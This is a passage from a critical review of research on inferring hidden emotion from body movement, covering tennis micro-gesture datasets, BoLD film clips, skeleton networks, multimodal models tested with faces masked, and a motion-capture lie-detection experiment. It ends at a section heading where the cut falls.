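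The form of the question also affects the result. In *Can Perceivers Differentiate Intense Facial Expressions?*, people had to choose between "winning" and "losing" for each isolated face, instead of rating it on a scale. They correctly identified 63.2% of the losing faces and 62.3% of the winning ones, which is above chance. They looked more at the mouth in the winning faces and more at the eyes in the losing ones.

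Later studies of conflicting cues found that the body has a strong influence, but their estimates of its strength differ. In *Can We Distinguish Emotions from Faces?*, 32 people rated both winning and losing faces as negative when they saw the faces alone. When they saw faces combined with bodies, their ratings mostly followed the body. The face still had some effect, since a winning body looked more positive with a winning face than with a losing one.

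In *Face-body integration of intense emotional expressions of victory and defeat*, 15 people rated how positive the face looked in each face-body composite. When face and body matched, winners averaged 6.82 and losers 3.78. A losing face on a winning body averaged 5.32 and a winning face on a losing body 5.51, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scores were about midway between those of matched winners and losers, so the body alone did not determine the ratings, and the two cues roughly cancelled out. Viewers were asked to rate the face, which may explain why it had as much influence as it did.

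These studies show that at moments of peak intensity, an openly displayed body usually tells viewers whether something good or bad has happened. They do not test whether the body gives away a feeling that someone is trying to hide, because the players were celebrating or despairing in public and had no reason to keep still. As *Compositionality in the language of emotion* notes, the researchers also assumed that winning a point means positive emotion and losing one means negative emotion. That assumption is reasonable for the second after a critical point but becomes less so as time passes.

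### iMiGUE: 359 press conferences

After a Grand Slam match, the players answer journalists' questions. Losers may hide disappointment to seem gracious, and winners may tone down their delight out of respect for the opponent. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *iMiGUE*, studied what players might still reveal through *micro-gestures*, small body movements such as touching the neck or crossing the fingers, which they define as unintentional and driven by inner feelings. Many of these are what Ekman and Friesen called adaptors. Xia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid-supervised Hypergraph-enhanced Transformer for Micro-gesture Based Emotion Recognition*, also include defensive movements, such as folding the arms, and fiddling with objects, such as clothes.

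The collection contains almost 35 hours of footage in 359 videos of 72 players, half of them women, from 28 countries and regions. Liu and colleagues masked the players' faces and removed their voices to protect their privacy.

Five trained annotators marked where each gesture in iMiGUE began and ended and assigned it to one of 32 categories, 31 for micro-gestures and one for all gestures that illustrate speech. Two annotators worked on every clip. The researchers measured agreement as twice the number of gestures on which both annotators agreed, divided by the total number the two had marked. The average was 0.81, which is the result when each annotator marks 100 gestures and they agree on 81. The team then discussed the disagreements and dropped the cases they could not settle, so the dataset leaves out some of the most ambiguous movements.

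This left 18,499 gestures, or about one every seven seconds. They last 2.55 seconds on average and range from a fifth of a second to more than 80 seconds.

Liu and colleagues labeled the emotion in each video as positive if the player had won the match and negative if the player had lost, which gave 258 positive videos and 101 negative ones. They chose the match result because it is objective, and they state that this assumes winning leads to a more positive state than losing.

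Labelling athletes by whether they won or lost has an advantage over the observers' labels used in most collections. A loser who smiles convincingly still counts as a loser, so to score well a system must find something in the video that differs between winners and losers, rather than merely copy what an onlooker would say.

### SMG: telling a story one has not read

A smaller collection, SMG (Spontaneous Micro-Gesture), was recorded in a laboratory. According to Xia and colleagues, 40 people with an average age of 25 had to convince others that they knew a story. Some had received a real story they could repeat, while others had received an empty one and had to make something up. The recordings last about 15 minutes per person and contain 71 episodes labeled relaxed and 71 labeled stressed.

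This comes closer to concealment than the press conferences do, because the people with the empty story had something to hide. But the label records which task a person had, and the tasks differ in more than stress. Inventing a story takes more mental effort than repeating one, and effort can change how much people move even when they feel calm. The nurse experiments had the same problem.

### Recognising the gesture

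A system that infers emotion from micro-gestures must first recognise what the person did, such as touching their neck, and then infer a feeling from it. Researchers report results on both steps as emotion understanding, but they have made far more progress on recognising gestures.

Since 2023, the annual MiGA challenge has tested systems on iMiGUE's 32 categories, using players who do not appear in the labelled training data. *A Multi-Modal Framework with Cross-Subject Pseudo-Labeling* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the winners' accuracy as 64.12% in 2023, 70.25% in 2024, 73.21% in 2025 and 74.66% in 2026. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

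Part of that margin over chance is easier to achieve than it looks. The most common category has more than 2,000 times as many examples as the rarest, so a program that always chose the most common one would score much higher than 3%. Accuracy also counts every clip equally, so a system can fail on most of the rare gestures and its score will barely drop. Each clip also contains a gesture that a human annotator has already found and cut out, whereas a system used in an airport or office would have to find the gestures itself.

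The rule about unseen players also has a loophole. Zhang and colleagues had their system label the test clips, then retrained it on the labels it was most confident about. The system thus learned from recordings of the people the competition would score it on, though without access to the correct labels. This raised the accuracy of one of their models from 61.70% to 66.65%. Someone using such a system on strangers could do the same only after collecting recordings of them.

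Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *iMiGUE-3K*, extended the original collection to 3,484 videos of 332 players, filmed over seven years. Only 341 have gesture labels. The researchers used the other 3,143 to teach their models what seated people generally look like when they move, hoping the models would then need fewer labels. Their best combination recognised 71.60% of the gestures, and the correct answer was among its five most likely guesses 95% of the time. Skeleton data alone reached only about 57.6%, against 69.42% for ordinary video, so keeping only the joints to protect privacy lowers accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

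Many of the remaining errors involve movements that look almost alike. Liu and colleagues cite covering the face and touching the forehead as one such pair, and touching the neck and covering the hollow at the base of the throat as another. The movements in each pair are only a few centimetres apart.

### Inferring the emotion from the gesture

Scores for the inference itself are much lower. Liu and colleagues tested seven systems on 100 iMiGUE videos, half of them from winners, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The systems scored between 50% and 60%. The best one first recognised the gestures, then passed the sequence to a second network trained to predict the match result. The best system that skipped the first step reached 57%, from which the researchers concluded that micro-gestures help.

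That difference amounts to three videos. Someone guessing at random would get at least 60 of 100 right about once in 35 attempts, and at least one of seven such guessers would do so nearly one time in five. The 2021 scores are therefore weak evidence that the players' movements revealed anything about the result.

Later scores are better. Xia and colleagues reached 70% on iMiGUE and 75% on SMG, using skeleton data and testing on unseen people. Guessing would rarely get 70 out of 100 right, but with so few videos the system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 78%. Versions of the model with a component removed scored 62% to 67% on the same videos. The researchers chose settings such as the number of layers by comparing scores on the two collections, which tends to inflate the chosen version's score. They also report that accuracy changes somewhat randomly as layers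 are added or removed.

Xia and colleagues' model classifies joint movements as "positive" or "negative" without identifying any gestures, so a high score doesn't show that it relied on micro-gestures. It could also be responding to how upright a player sits or how much the player gestures while talking.

The newest result is lower again. Wang and colleagues tested their models on 93 interviews with players who were not in the labelled training set, and reached 64% accuracy. A program that always answered "won" would have scored 56%, or about eight fewer correct videos, because the player had won in 52 of the 93. Two competing systems that also analysed facial expressions scored 63%. The researchers did not compare their models with systems that used the words of the interview, since what players say can reveal the result.

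| Task | System | Accuracy | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the gesture (32 categories) | Best in Liu and colleagues, 2021 | 61.1% | About 3% by even guessing |
| Name the gesture (32 categories) | Challenge winner in Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 74.7% | About 3% by even guessing |
| Won or lost (iMiGUE) | Best in Liu and colleagues, 2021 | 60% | 50% by guessing |
| Won or lost (iMiGUE) | Xia and colleagues, 2025 | 70% | 50% by guessing |
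| Won or lost (iMiGUE-3K) | Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 64% | 56% by always answering "won" |
| Relaxed or stressed (SMG) | Xia and colleagues, 2025 | 75% | About 50% by guessing |

The 64% may also be affected by overlap between the players used for preparatory training and those used for testing. Wang and colleagues divided their collection by video, so the same player can appear in both the labelled and the unlabelled part. The labelled part covers 75 players and the unlabelled part 319, but there are only 332 players in total, so at least 62 of the 75 appear in both. The preparatory training therefore included at least 25 of the 38 test players. It did not include whether those players won, so the effect may be small.

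Accuracy on a balanced test also overstates how useful a verdict would be. Only 20% of the videos in the whole iMiGUE-3K collection show losers. Suppose a system correctly identifies 70% of losers and 70% of winners. Among 1,000 such videos, it would flag 140 of the 200 losers as losers, but also 240 of the 800 winners. Only 37% of the players it flagged would have lost.

### Adding gestures to words

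Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-free Artificial Emotional Intelligence via Micro-Gesture Understanding*, tested whether gestures add information to what a player says. They gave two older language models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, the text of each interview and asked whether the player had won. They then added a list of the player's gestures with the time of each.

GPT-4 picked the winner more than 90% of the time when it was given the names of the players and the tournament. To keep the models from relying on memorized outcomes, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to blank out names, results and emotional words in the interviews. GPT-3.5 was right about 58–60% of the time from the remaining text, and adding the gestures raised this to 66–67%. Gemini Pro improved less, from about 59–61% to 61–64%.

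This is some evidence that a list of gestures contains information about the match result that the censored text lacks. It is weaker evidence about people who conceal their feelings, because the removed words may have included open expressions of disappointment. A listener in the room, who heard those words, may have learned nothing more from the gestures.

Gao and colleagues also collected the gestures cited in the explanations when a model corrected a wrong answer. Crossing the fingers, covering the face and rubbing the hands counted as signs of defeat, while moving the torso and scratching the head or arms counted as signs of victory. Touching the neck, shaking the shoulders and breathing deeply counted as signs of either, depending on the context. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers interpret touching the neck or head as tension or chagrin. If scratching the head can mean either triumph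 or chagrin, recognising the gesture correctly isn't enough to identify the emotion.

### What the match result leaves out

Wang and colleagues call the result a "proxy" for the player's underlying emotional state, but the two can differ. A player returning from injury may lose to the champion in five sets and feel relieved to have lasted that long. A favourite may win after playing badly and worry about the next round, or may be bored by repetitive questions. Each interview also gets a single label, although a player's feelings may change with each question and interviews in the larger collection can last more than 40 minutes.

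The match result also correlates with things other than emotion. Every match has one winner and one loser, yet four out of five videos in iMiGUE-3K show winners. The losers whose interviews were posted online are probably the better-known ones, and frequent winners have the most practice at press conferences. A system could therefore learn to tell experienced speakers from inexperienced ones, or tired players from fresh ones, and score above chance without detecting any emotion. Testing on unseen players does not fix this, because those who win often will also tend to be experienced.

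Fidgeting has many causes besides hidden feeling. People touch their faces out of habit, because they itch or because the room is hot, and a winner who dislikes cameras may rub his hands as much as a loser does. Micro-gestures are also very common. When Wang and colleagues picked clips at random from the original test videos, about 40% overlapped a labelled gesture for at least half of their length. Since both winners and losers make these movements frequently, any information must lie in modest differences in how often they make each one.

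None of the labels records what a player felt or whether the player was hiding it. A loser who slumps and sighs gets the same label as one who smiles and jokes while twisting a ring. A system that recognises only open gloom would get the first player right and the second wrong, but its overall accuracy would not show this difference. To test whether the system detects hidden feelings, researchers would have to ask the players what they felt, pick out the interviews in which people who saw the player's face and heard the player's voice were fooled, and score the system on those alone.

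Xia and colleagues report that, on SMG, untrained people correctly told relaxed from stressed participants 48% of the time from the skeleton and 53% from the video, which is about chance. Three university staff with training in psychology and micro-gestures reached 66% from the skeleton and 75% from the video. Xia and colleagues conclude that their model, at 75%, matches experts. The trained judges did better with the video, and they tended to use facial expressions and overall impressions as well as gestures. If participants' faces had hidden the stress while their bodies revealed it, seeing the face should have misled the judges, as it seems to have misled the people who judged the nurses. But the video may have helped for other reasons, such as a clearer view of the fingers.

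### Are micro-gestures hard to control?

The case for studying micro-gestures assumes that people cannot easily suppress them. Liu and colleagues give several reasons for this. Players must answer quickly and have had little time to prepare. The gestures soothe or protect the person making them rather than signal to others, so people have less reason to control them. Most also go unnoticed during a conversation. Liu and colleagues quote the claim that "the subconscious mind acts automatically and independently of our verbal lie". Wang and colleagues also write that people are less likely to consciously control or mask these gestures.

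The reasoning resembles Ekman and Friesen's explanation of leakage. To support it, Liu and colleagues cite a popular guide to gestures around the world, a textbook on nonverbal communication, a book on Gestalt therapy and Ekman's *Telling Lies*. They also cite the 2012 experiments on tennis players as evidence that micro-gestures help to reveal suppressed emotions, but the photographs in those experiments show large, open reactions from people who were suppressing nothing.

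Neither the iMiGUE papers nor Xia and colleagues' study tested whether people can control these movements. No player was told to keep still, and SMG compares a real story with an empty one, without asking anyone to suppress their gestures. Evidence from other studies is discouraging. The nurses did not touch themselves more when they lied, and people Gross and Levenson asked to hide their disgust moved less than the others.

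Tennis players are also unusual subjects because they have so much practice at facing cameras and journalists. The 332 players in iMiGUE-3K appear in more than ten videos each on average. Ekman and Friesen did not expect leakage from people so practised, or from anyone who knew what gave them away. Researchers could test whether knowing makes a difference by telling only some participants that a computer is analysing their hand movements, then comparing the two groups.

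## Film clips: the Body Language Dataset and its successors

The Body Language Dataset (BoLD) contains 9,876 film clips of actors, whose job is to show feelings they may not have. Luo, Ye and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *ARBEE*, together with a recognition system of the same name. The dataset's ground truth is the emotion that viewers saw in each clip. Luo and colleagues hoped that such systems would help police identify threats at airports and assess the emotions and "deceptive motives" of suspects under interrogation. In both settings, people may have strong reasons to hide what they feel.

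### From 150 films to 13,239 characters

Luo and colleagues built the Body Language Dataset (BoLD) from 150 films, 220 hours in all, because they found that many videos posted online were badly filmed and covered a narrow range of emotions. A program cut the films wherever the scene or the camera angle changed, which produced 122,129 short clips. Pose-estimation software then located each person's joints, and a tracking program followed each person from frame to frame. The researchers dropped facial close-ups by requiring at least three of a character's wrists, elbows and shoulders to be visible. They selected 48,037 characters for labelling, and the published dataset covers 13,239. According to *BQA* (2024), which turns BoLD into quiz questions for video language models, a clip lasts about five seconds.

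The labellers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Five of them were meant to judge each character. They ticked whichever of 26 emotions applied, from peace and affection to embarrassment and suffering, and rated valence, arousal and dominance (how far the character controls other people or the surroundings) from 1 to 10. Luo and colleagues had tried a list of six basic emotions in a pilot, but the participants often found that none of the six fitted.

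The workers could see the character's face and surroundings and hear the dialogue. Luo and colleagues allowed this to make the labels as accurate as possible. A BoLD label is therefore a judgement of the whole performance, and a program that receives only the joints has to reproduce a judgement that may have been based on a smile or a line of dialogue. BoLD is also unsuitable for testing leakage because it has no separate labels for what the body alone conveyed.

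### How the researchers screened the labellers

Workers first took a short empathy test, and only those who scored above average could continue. Software then checked their answers for consistency. For example, ticking "happiness" but placing the character in the lower half of the valence scale counted as inconsistent, and two inconsistent answers in a batch of twenty meant failure. Each batch also contained one of nine control clips on which a small trusted group had largely agreed. The accepted range was generous. For an obviously sad clip, any valence rating up to 6 passed.

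These checks miss some careless workers and fail some honest ones, so Luo and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate each worker's reliability from the whole pattern of ratings. They barred workers with low estimates and weighted the remaining workers' ratings by reliability.

The checks make random clicking less profitable, but they also favour conventional readings. One purpose of the empathy test was to reduce the number of honest workers whose judgements differ from everyone else's. The software treats an answer as a mistake if a worker notices that a character is forcing a smile, ticks "happiness" for the smile and rates the valence low because the character seems miserable.

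### How far the labellers agreed

Luo and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa averaged 0.154 over the 26 emotions, and leaving out the least reliable workers raised it only to 0.173.

Among workers who watched the same five-second clips, agreement was highest for happiness (0.385), anger (0.287) and pain (0.273), and close to chance for embarrassment (0.066) and yearning (0.030). The same workers reached 0.863 agreement on the character's gender, so carelessness can't explain much of the disagreement about emotion.

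A label that combines five opinions is more consistent than any single opinion, but no system can predict it much better than that consistency allows. Low scores on BoLD are therefore partly due to inconsistent labels.

### ARBEE's two routes from film to emotion

In one approach, Luo and colleagues used the skeleton to compute the area the body covers, the distances between parts such as the hands and head, and the speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the joints. They call these Laban features, although they are simple measurements that stand in for the qualities a Laban expert would describe. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, learned to predict the labels from 2,216 such numbers per character. The researchers also gave the joint positions directly to a graph convolutional network.

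The other approach uses the video images directly. Luo and colleagues took existing deep networks, designed to recognise activities such as sports and housework, and trained them on video cropped to one character. The networks could therefore use clothing, the face and any background inside the crop.

| What the system received | Mean average precision | Chance of ranking a clip with the emotion above one without it |
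|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random ranking) | 10.55% | 50% |
| Skeleton, graph network | 12.63% | 56.0% |
| Skeleton, Laban features | 13.59% | 57.7% |
| Video of the face only | 16.21% | 62.2% |
| Video of the body with the face hidden | 16.61% | 62.3% |
| Video of the whole body | 17.02% | 62.7% |
| ARBEE (whole body, face and Laban features) | 17.14% | 63.5% |

The hand-built features beat the graph network, but they mostly captured arousal. Hand acceleration alone accounted for about 10% of the variation in arousal ratings. No feature accounted for as much as 2% of the variation in valence, dominance or any of the 26 emotions.

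The video networks did best on emotions that the workers agreed about, such as happiness, affection, sadness and anger. They too predicted arousal better than valence, while people did the opposite. Luo and colleagues scored individual workers on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. Workers at the top-10% level scored 0.48 on valence and −0.01 on arousal. Viewers seem to judge whether a character feels good or bad from cues that the networks missed.

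Hiding the face lowered the video network's score by only 0.4 percentage points. This supports the researchers' view that the body carries usable information, but only about the emotion a character displays. The workers had seen the face when they chose the label, and in most scenes an actor's face and body presumably convey the same emotion.

### What 17% means

A random ranking scores 10.55%, the average share of test characters who have a given label. ARBEE's 17.14% is about 1.6 times as high.

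The test set contains 2,864 characters, and an emotion of average frequency applies to about 302 of them. Suppose a user searches for that emotion and looks at the first 302 characters the system lists. Luo and colleagues' figures for this kind of search average 20%, so about 60 of the 302 would be right, compared with about 32 if the user picked at random. The search would miss about 240 characters who have the label.

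The average combines very different results for different emotions. Of the first 100 characters that the system returned for happiness, 36 had that label, compared with 8 for fear and 5 for embarrassment. Fear and embarrassment are also feelings that people may want to hide at a checkpoint or in an interview.

The test was fairly strict. Luo and colleagues kept all the clips from each film in the same part of the data, so a network couldn't score well by recognising a character or a set from its training clips.

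### Reading the room

The next large gains came from using information about the setting as well as the body. *BEE-NET* (Dehshibi and Masip, 2024) added components that recognise places and objects to an emotion network. The system learned how often each emotion occurs in each setting and adjusted its predictions accordingly. It reached 23.18%, against 11.75% for chance on the same test set.

*BEE-NET* reports figures that are not directly comparable with ARBEE's. Its headline score of 66.33% comes from a different formula, under which random guessing already scores 61.75%. Dehshibi and Masip also divided the clips at random and do not mention keeping clips from the same film together, so the training clips may have shown the same characters and rooms as the test clips.

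BEE-NET takes a single still frame as its input, so its gain cannot come from movement. When Dehshibi and Masip removed the component that recognises places, one score fell from 23.18% to 15.23%. When they blacked out the faces and retrained the system, the headline score fell to 62.35%, just above chance. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the face mattered little, so how well emotion can be recognised without the face in these clips depends a good deal on the system and the measure.

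*VLLMs Provide Better Context for Emotion Understanding Through Common Sense Reasoning* (2024) reports 26.66% for a system that uses a vision-language model's reasoning about the scene. The best earlier system in its comparison, which uses Luo and colleagues' own figures, scored 22.51%. Progress has been slower on EMOTIC, a collection of photographs that uses the same 26 categories. The 2024 comparison included a system that scored 35.16% on EMOTIC. *A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context* (2026) reached 34.52% by combining body and scene, and none of the extensions it tested did better.

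Using the setting makes sense when the aim is to match viewers, who also use it. Wang and colleagues, whose overview of emotion in visual media shares several contributors with BoLD, note that people at a birthday party are more likely to be happy than sad. But display rules also depend on the setting, and a system that has learned to expect happiness at weddings will be more confident in labelling a sad but smiling guest happy. The setting therefore pushes the system towards the expected emotion in the situations where people have most reason to fake it.

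### Laban experts and skeleton networks

Other researchers have tried to describe movement better instead of adding information about the scene. Wu, Davaasuren and colleagues (2023), in *Bodily expressed emotion understanding through integrating Laban movement analysis*, had a certified Laban analyst mark eleven movement qualities in 1,600 film clips. Earlier psychological studies had linked four of them to sadness and the other seven to happiness. In the clips, a sinking torso and a dropped head were associated with sadness, and lightness and rising with happiness. Jumping and rotation were not significantly linked to either emotion. But the annotators who marked the movements also chose the emotion labels, so some of the agreement with the earlier studies may reflect their knowledge of the theory.

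Networks recognised these qualities fairly well. The best video network scored 53.67% and the best skeleton network 50.30%, while chance is about 32% because a clip contains 3.2 of the qualities on average. Skeletons were nearly as good as video for describing how someone moves, but clearly worse for predicting BoLD's emotion labels. Video's advantage on emotion probably comes from faces, clothes and surroundings. A network that Wu and colleagues trained on both the Laban labels and BoLD's emotion labels did better than the networks they trained on emotion alone.

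Recent work on skeleton data has moved to DIEM-A, a collection in which 97 Asian performers act out twelve emotions, including jealousy, guilt, gratitude and pride. Each clip is labelled with the emotion the performer was trying to show. Arzate Cruz, Gkikas and Asadi (2026), in *Efficient and Interpretable Body-Based Emotion Recognition with Lightweight Temporal Convolutional Networks*, tested networks on performers who were not in the training data. Random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time, and a graph network reached 27.1%. A much smaller network that does not model how the joints connect came within 1.6 points of that and took about 1.1 milliseconds per clip instead of 13.9. Networks given only the upper body did almost as well as those given the whole body (23.1% against 24.9%), while those given only the torso reached 17.4%.

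Nishida and Ishiguro (2026) won a competition on the same collection by averaging the outputs of eleven networks that tend to make different mistakes (*Orthogonal Ensembles and Tested Explanations for Performer-Independent Body-Motion Emotion Recognition*). Their system scored 37.5% on 18 performers who were not in the training data. It often mistook jealousy for contempt, and guilt for sadness or shame.

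The skeleton methods compared earlier scored above 95% on acted emotions, mostly in tests where the same performers could appear in the training data. Scores on DIEM-A are lower partly because it has more emotions, several of which resemble one another. Nishida and Ishiguro also point to personal styles of moving, arguing that two people acting the same emotion can differ as much as one person acting two emotions. People hiding a feeling vary just as much in style, and they are not trying to be understood.

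### When the face is hidden from large multimodal models

Large multimodal models take in pictures, sound and text, and can label emotions without special training. *Anatomy of a Feeling* (2025) tested such models on photographs with the faces masked, including one collection in which people posed each emotion for the camera. In *Face Is Not All You Need*, published in November, Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on MIME, a benchmark of 2,000 video segments from social media and existing emotion collections. They degraded the face, or removed the sound or the picture, and asked the models to choose among seven emotions, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

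| What the models received | Segments (approximate) | Average accuracy of the seven models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 400 | 38% | 51% |
| Blurred facial detail | 158 | 38% | 51% |
| Heavily degraded face | 241 | 40% | 49% |
| No sound | 400 | 38% | 51% |
| Blurred facial detail, no sound | 208 | 30% | 41% |
| Heavily degraded face, no sound | 192 | 44% | 50% |
| Sound only | 400 | 45% | 50% |

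Jia and colleagues conclude that body language and scene compensate when the face is degraded. Models can choose the right label well above chance with a heavily degraded face and no sound, but the scores do not measure how much of the lost information the body and scene replaced. On average, the models did better without a clear face or any sound than with the full clips, and it is hard to believe that removing evidence caused the improvement.

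The likely explanation is that each condition uses different segments. The reported percentages fit the group sizes in the table, which add up to almost exactly 2,000. If so, some groups were easier than others. Showing each model the same segments with and without the face would isolate the effect of hiding it. No condition hides only the body or only the background, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model relied on body language, such as a clenched fist, or on the setting, such as a funeral.

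Jia and colleagues also had an AI model, Qwen3.5-plus, score the explanations of all seven models, including its own, out of ten. Every model scored lower for inferring emotion than for describing what was visible and audible. Qwen3.5-plus, for example, got 5.32 for inference and 6.70 for description. It also received the highest overall score for its explanations, although Gemini 3.1 Flash chose the labels more accurately. Its scores as judge closely matched those of three human experts on 173 samples, which makes serious bias towards its own explanations less likely. None of the seven models is among the strongest available in late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

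In a preliminary test, Nishida and Ishiguro showed a vision-language model moving skeletons with no face or scene, and it ranked the correct emotion last of twelve. This suggests that these models may depend heavily on cues other than movement.

### What an actor's performance can teach a system

A film scene involves at least three emotions that a viewer may confuse: the one the character shows, the one the character feels, and the one the actor feels. Suppose a widow laughs at a party to hide her grief. The actress playing her may feel neither amusement nor grief, or she may have worked herself into real sorrow. Viewers who have watched the film from the beginning know about the widow's grief, but a worker who sees five seconds of the party will probably tick "happiness".

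When a character hides grief behind apparent happiness, a system's BoLD score rises if it answers "happiness" and falls if it detects the grief. A high score shows that a system recognises conventional displays of emotion as viewers do. It does not show that the system can tell whether anyone feels the emotion, because BoLD does not record what the actors felt.

Films are also an unusually bad place to learn about concealed emotion because actors need an audience to notice their feelings, which people in ordinary life may hope to hide. Wang and colleagues point out that actors coordinate voice, face and body to tell a story, and that editors cut films so that viewers from other backgrounds can follow the emotion. Even when a character is hiding something, a good actor usually lets the audience see the effort, so a system that learned to spot signs of that effort would have learned how actors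 portray concealment.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless claim that subtle emotions are hard to fake with the body, and list this as an advantage of reading body language. They cite no evidence for the claim, and hope that such systems will help the police identify deception. Their clips come from the same film collection as BoLD's. If the performances convinced viewers, the actors successfully faked emotions with their bodies, unless they felt what they portrayed, in which case the clips do not test faking.

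There are still good reasons to use actors. Wang and colleagues note that provoking intense feelings in a laboratory raises ethical and practical problems, and that emotions outside the laboratory are often mixed. Researchers working with actors can also record which emotion the performer intended, which the performer felt and which viewers saw. A dataset with all three would be far more useful for studying faked emotion than clips from finished films.

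Newer collections include more complicated displays. *Not all Blends are Equal* (2026) presents recordings of 58 actors portraying single emotions and blends of emotions with face, body and voice, labeled for how prominent each emotion in a blend is. Masking can also produce a blend, when traces of the hidden feeling show through the false one. But these actors were trying to show both emotions, whereas someone masking a feeling is trying to show only one.

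### Movement that nobody acted

Some researchers have recorded people who were not acting. Kleinsmith, Bianchi-Berthouze and Steed (2011) recorded the postures of people playing sports games on a Nintendo Wii, which players control by moving their bodies. A player might slump after missing a shot, for example, without being asked to act sad. According to Lu and colleagues, the researchers had observers judge the postures and trained recognition models on those judgements. In a later study with similar games, Savva and colleagues reported that an automatic system was about as accurate as human raters.

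The movements in these studies are spontaneous, which removes one difference between the laboratory and ordinary life. But observers still label the emotions, and they would probably label a player who laughs off an embarrassing defeat as amused. A system that matches human raters would then misread such players as often as the raters do.

The MPI Emotional Body Expression Database contains emotional scenarios performed by eight amateur actors, along with the performers' own reports and observers' judgements. Comparing the reports with the judgements shows how often observers recognise the emotion an actor is performing, but not how often they would recognise an emotion someone is trying to hide.

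A direct test would train a system on acted movement, then compare its labels for spontaneous movement with what people say they felt. Accuracy would probably drop a lot. Networks trained on some of DIEM-A's performers mislabel most clips of the others, even though all the performers acted the same twelve emotions in similar scenarios. Moving to spontaneous movement would change the situation and the purpose of the movement as well as the person.

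The 2026 studies by Hong and colleagues and by El-Tawil and colleagues also suggest caution, because their models agreed more closely with observers than with people's own reports. Participants in neither study were asked to hide anything, and hiding their feelings would probably widen the gap.

### Culture and the reading of posture

The emotion labels in BoLD also depend on who assigns them. More than 300 workers rated each of the nine control clips, so Luo and colleagues could compare groups. Age and gender made little difference, but the workers' ethnicity strongly affected valence ratings in seven of the nine clips. For one character, Asian workers gave an average valence of 5.56, White workers 4.41 and African American workers 4.12. Asian workers also rated the character's arousal lower, at 7.20, compared with 8.21 for White workers and 8.27 for African American workers.

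Luo and colleagues suggest that Asian viewers tend to interpret other people's emotions more positively. But about 1,200 workers described themselves as Asian and 1,119 lived in India, so the difference may largely be between India and the United States. Nine clips are also too few to represent films in general.

White workers made up 57% of the labellers and Asian workers 21%. A different mix would have produced different ground truth for the same movements, so a system's measured accuracy could change even if its predictions stayed the same.

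Norms affect how people interpret displays of emotion as well as how they express it. Wang and colleagues report that viewers judge the same display as less intense where people usually express emotion openly than where restraint is the norm. A system trained on the judgments of viewers in one place may therefore overstate or understate the emotion of someone from another, even if that person isn't hiding anything.

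Differences between groups in a dataset are also easy to mistake for cultural differences. In cross-validation tests, Nishida and Ishiguro's system scored 38.9% on Taiwanese performers and 35.3% on Japanese ones. They do not attribute the gap to culture, because the recordings date from different periods and each performer moves in a personal way. They also found that some measurements of the performers' contact with the floor strongly indicated which country a performer came from, so a system given these measurements could learn about nationality while appearing to learn about emotion.

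### Where the display is enough

Many uses of emotion recognition do not require knowing what anyone feels. Someone searching a film archive for angry scenes wants scenes that look angry to viewers, so BoLD's labels are the right ground truth, whatever the actor felt. Wang and colleagues suggest using similar systems to describe characters' emotions to blind audiences, who would then learn what sighted viewers can see.

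The same holds for producing movement. An animator who wants a character to look sad needs to know which movements viewers take for sadness. Wang and colleagues describe adding the qualities of an emotion to a robot's ordinary gestures, so that even reaching for an object can look cheerful or dejected. A conventional display is enough for this task, since nobody supposes that the robot has the feeling.

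Robots that respond to people are a harder case. Recognising a displayed emotion helps a robot behave politely, and Arzate Cruz and colleagues tested small networks that are fast enough for real-time use. They recommend treating the output as a supporting signal, reporting its uncertainty, and not using it for hiring, policing, diagnosis or access control. They also warn against taking it as an objective reading of someone's internal state. A robot can suitably answer a patient's smile with a cheerful reply, but staff who relied on it to find patients in distress would miss those who smile to avoid being a nuisance.

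## Liars in motion-capture suits

In an experiment at Lancaster University in England, sensors tracked people's joints while 45 of them lied to an interviewer and 45 told the truth. Unlike actors in film clips, the liars really were hiding something, and the researchers knew who was lying because they had assigned the lies. This is the closest anyone has come to directly testing whether a machine can detect deliberate concealment from body movement, although the participants were hiding facts, not emotions.

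### A computer game and a missing £5 note

Van der Zee, Poppe and colleagues (2019), in *To freeze or not to freeze*, divided 180 students and employees into 90 pairs, each with an interviewer and an interviewee. Half of the interviewees, who were told to answer truthfully, played a maze game called Never End for seven minutes and took a lost wallet containing a £5 note to a lost-property box. The other half, who were told to lie, read an information sheet about the game instead of playing it, took the note from the wallet, hid it on their body and prepared a story about handing the wallet in.

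Each pair then sat face to face, with no table between them, in suits fitted with 17 motion sensors. The interviewer read scripted questions about the game for two and a half minutes and about the money for another two and a half. The questions about the game went in reverse order, from its end to its start, because earlier research had found this especially hard for liars. Interviewees expected to enter a draw for £50 if they convinced the interviewer on both topics.

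This design avoids a weakness of the experiments with student nurses, whose honest interview always came first and involved gentler questions. Here, liars and truth-tellers answered the same questions in the same order. But truth-tellers had just played a game and walked to another room, while liars had studied a sheet of paper and had to invent details. The labels therefore reflect more than concealment, as they do for the real and empty stories in the SMG collection.

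### Adding up 23 joints

Software turned the sensor readings into three-dimensional positions for 23 joints. The researchers removed the effect of where in the room a person was, then compared each frame of the recording with the next:

movement from frame t to frame t+1 = the sum, over all 23 joints, of the distance between a joint's position at t and its position at t+1

If a hand moves 0.10 cm between two frames, the wrist 0.06 cm and the forearm 0.04 cm, while everything else stays still, the sum is 0.20 cm. At 60 frames per second, a person who kept moving at this rate would score 12 cm per second. To score one arm, the researchers lined up successive frames at the shoulder so that leaning forward did not count as moving the arm.

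This measure picks up movements too small for someone watching a video to notice, and nobody has to decide beforehand which gestures matter. But it adds together illustrators, adaptors and shifts in the chair, so it can't show which of them changed.

### Liars moved more

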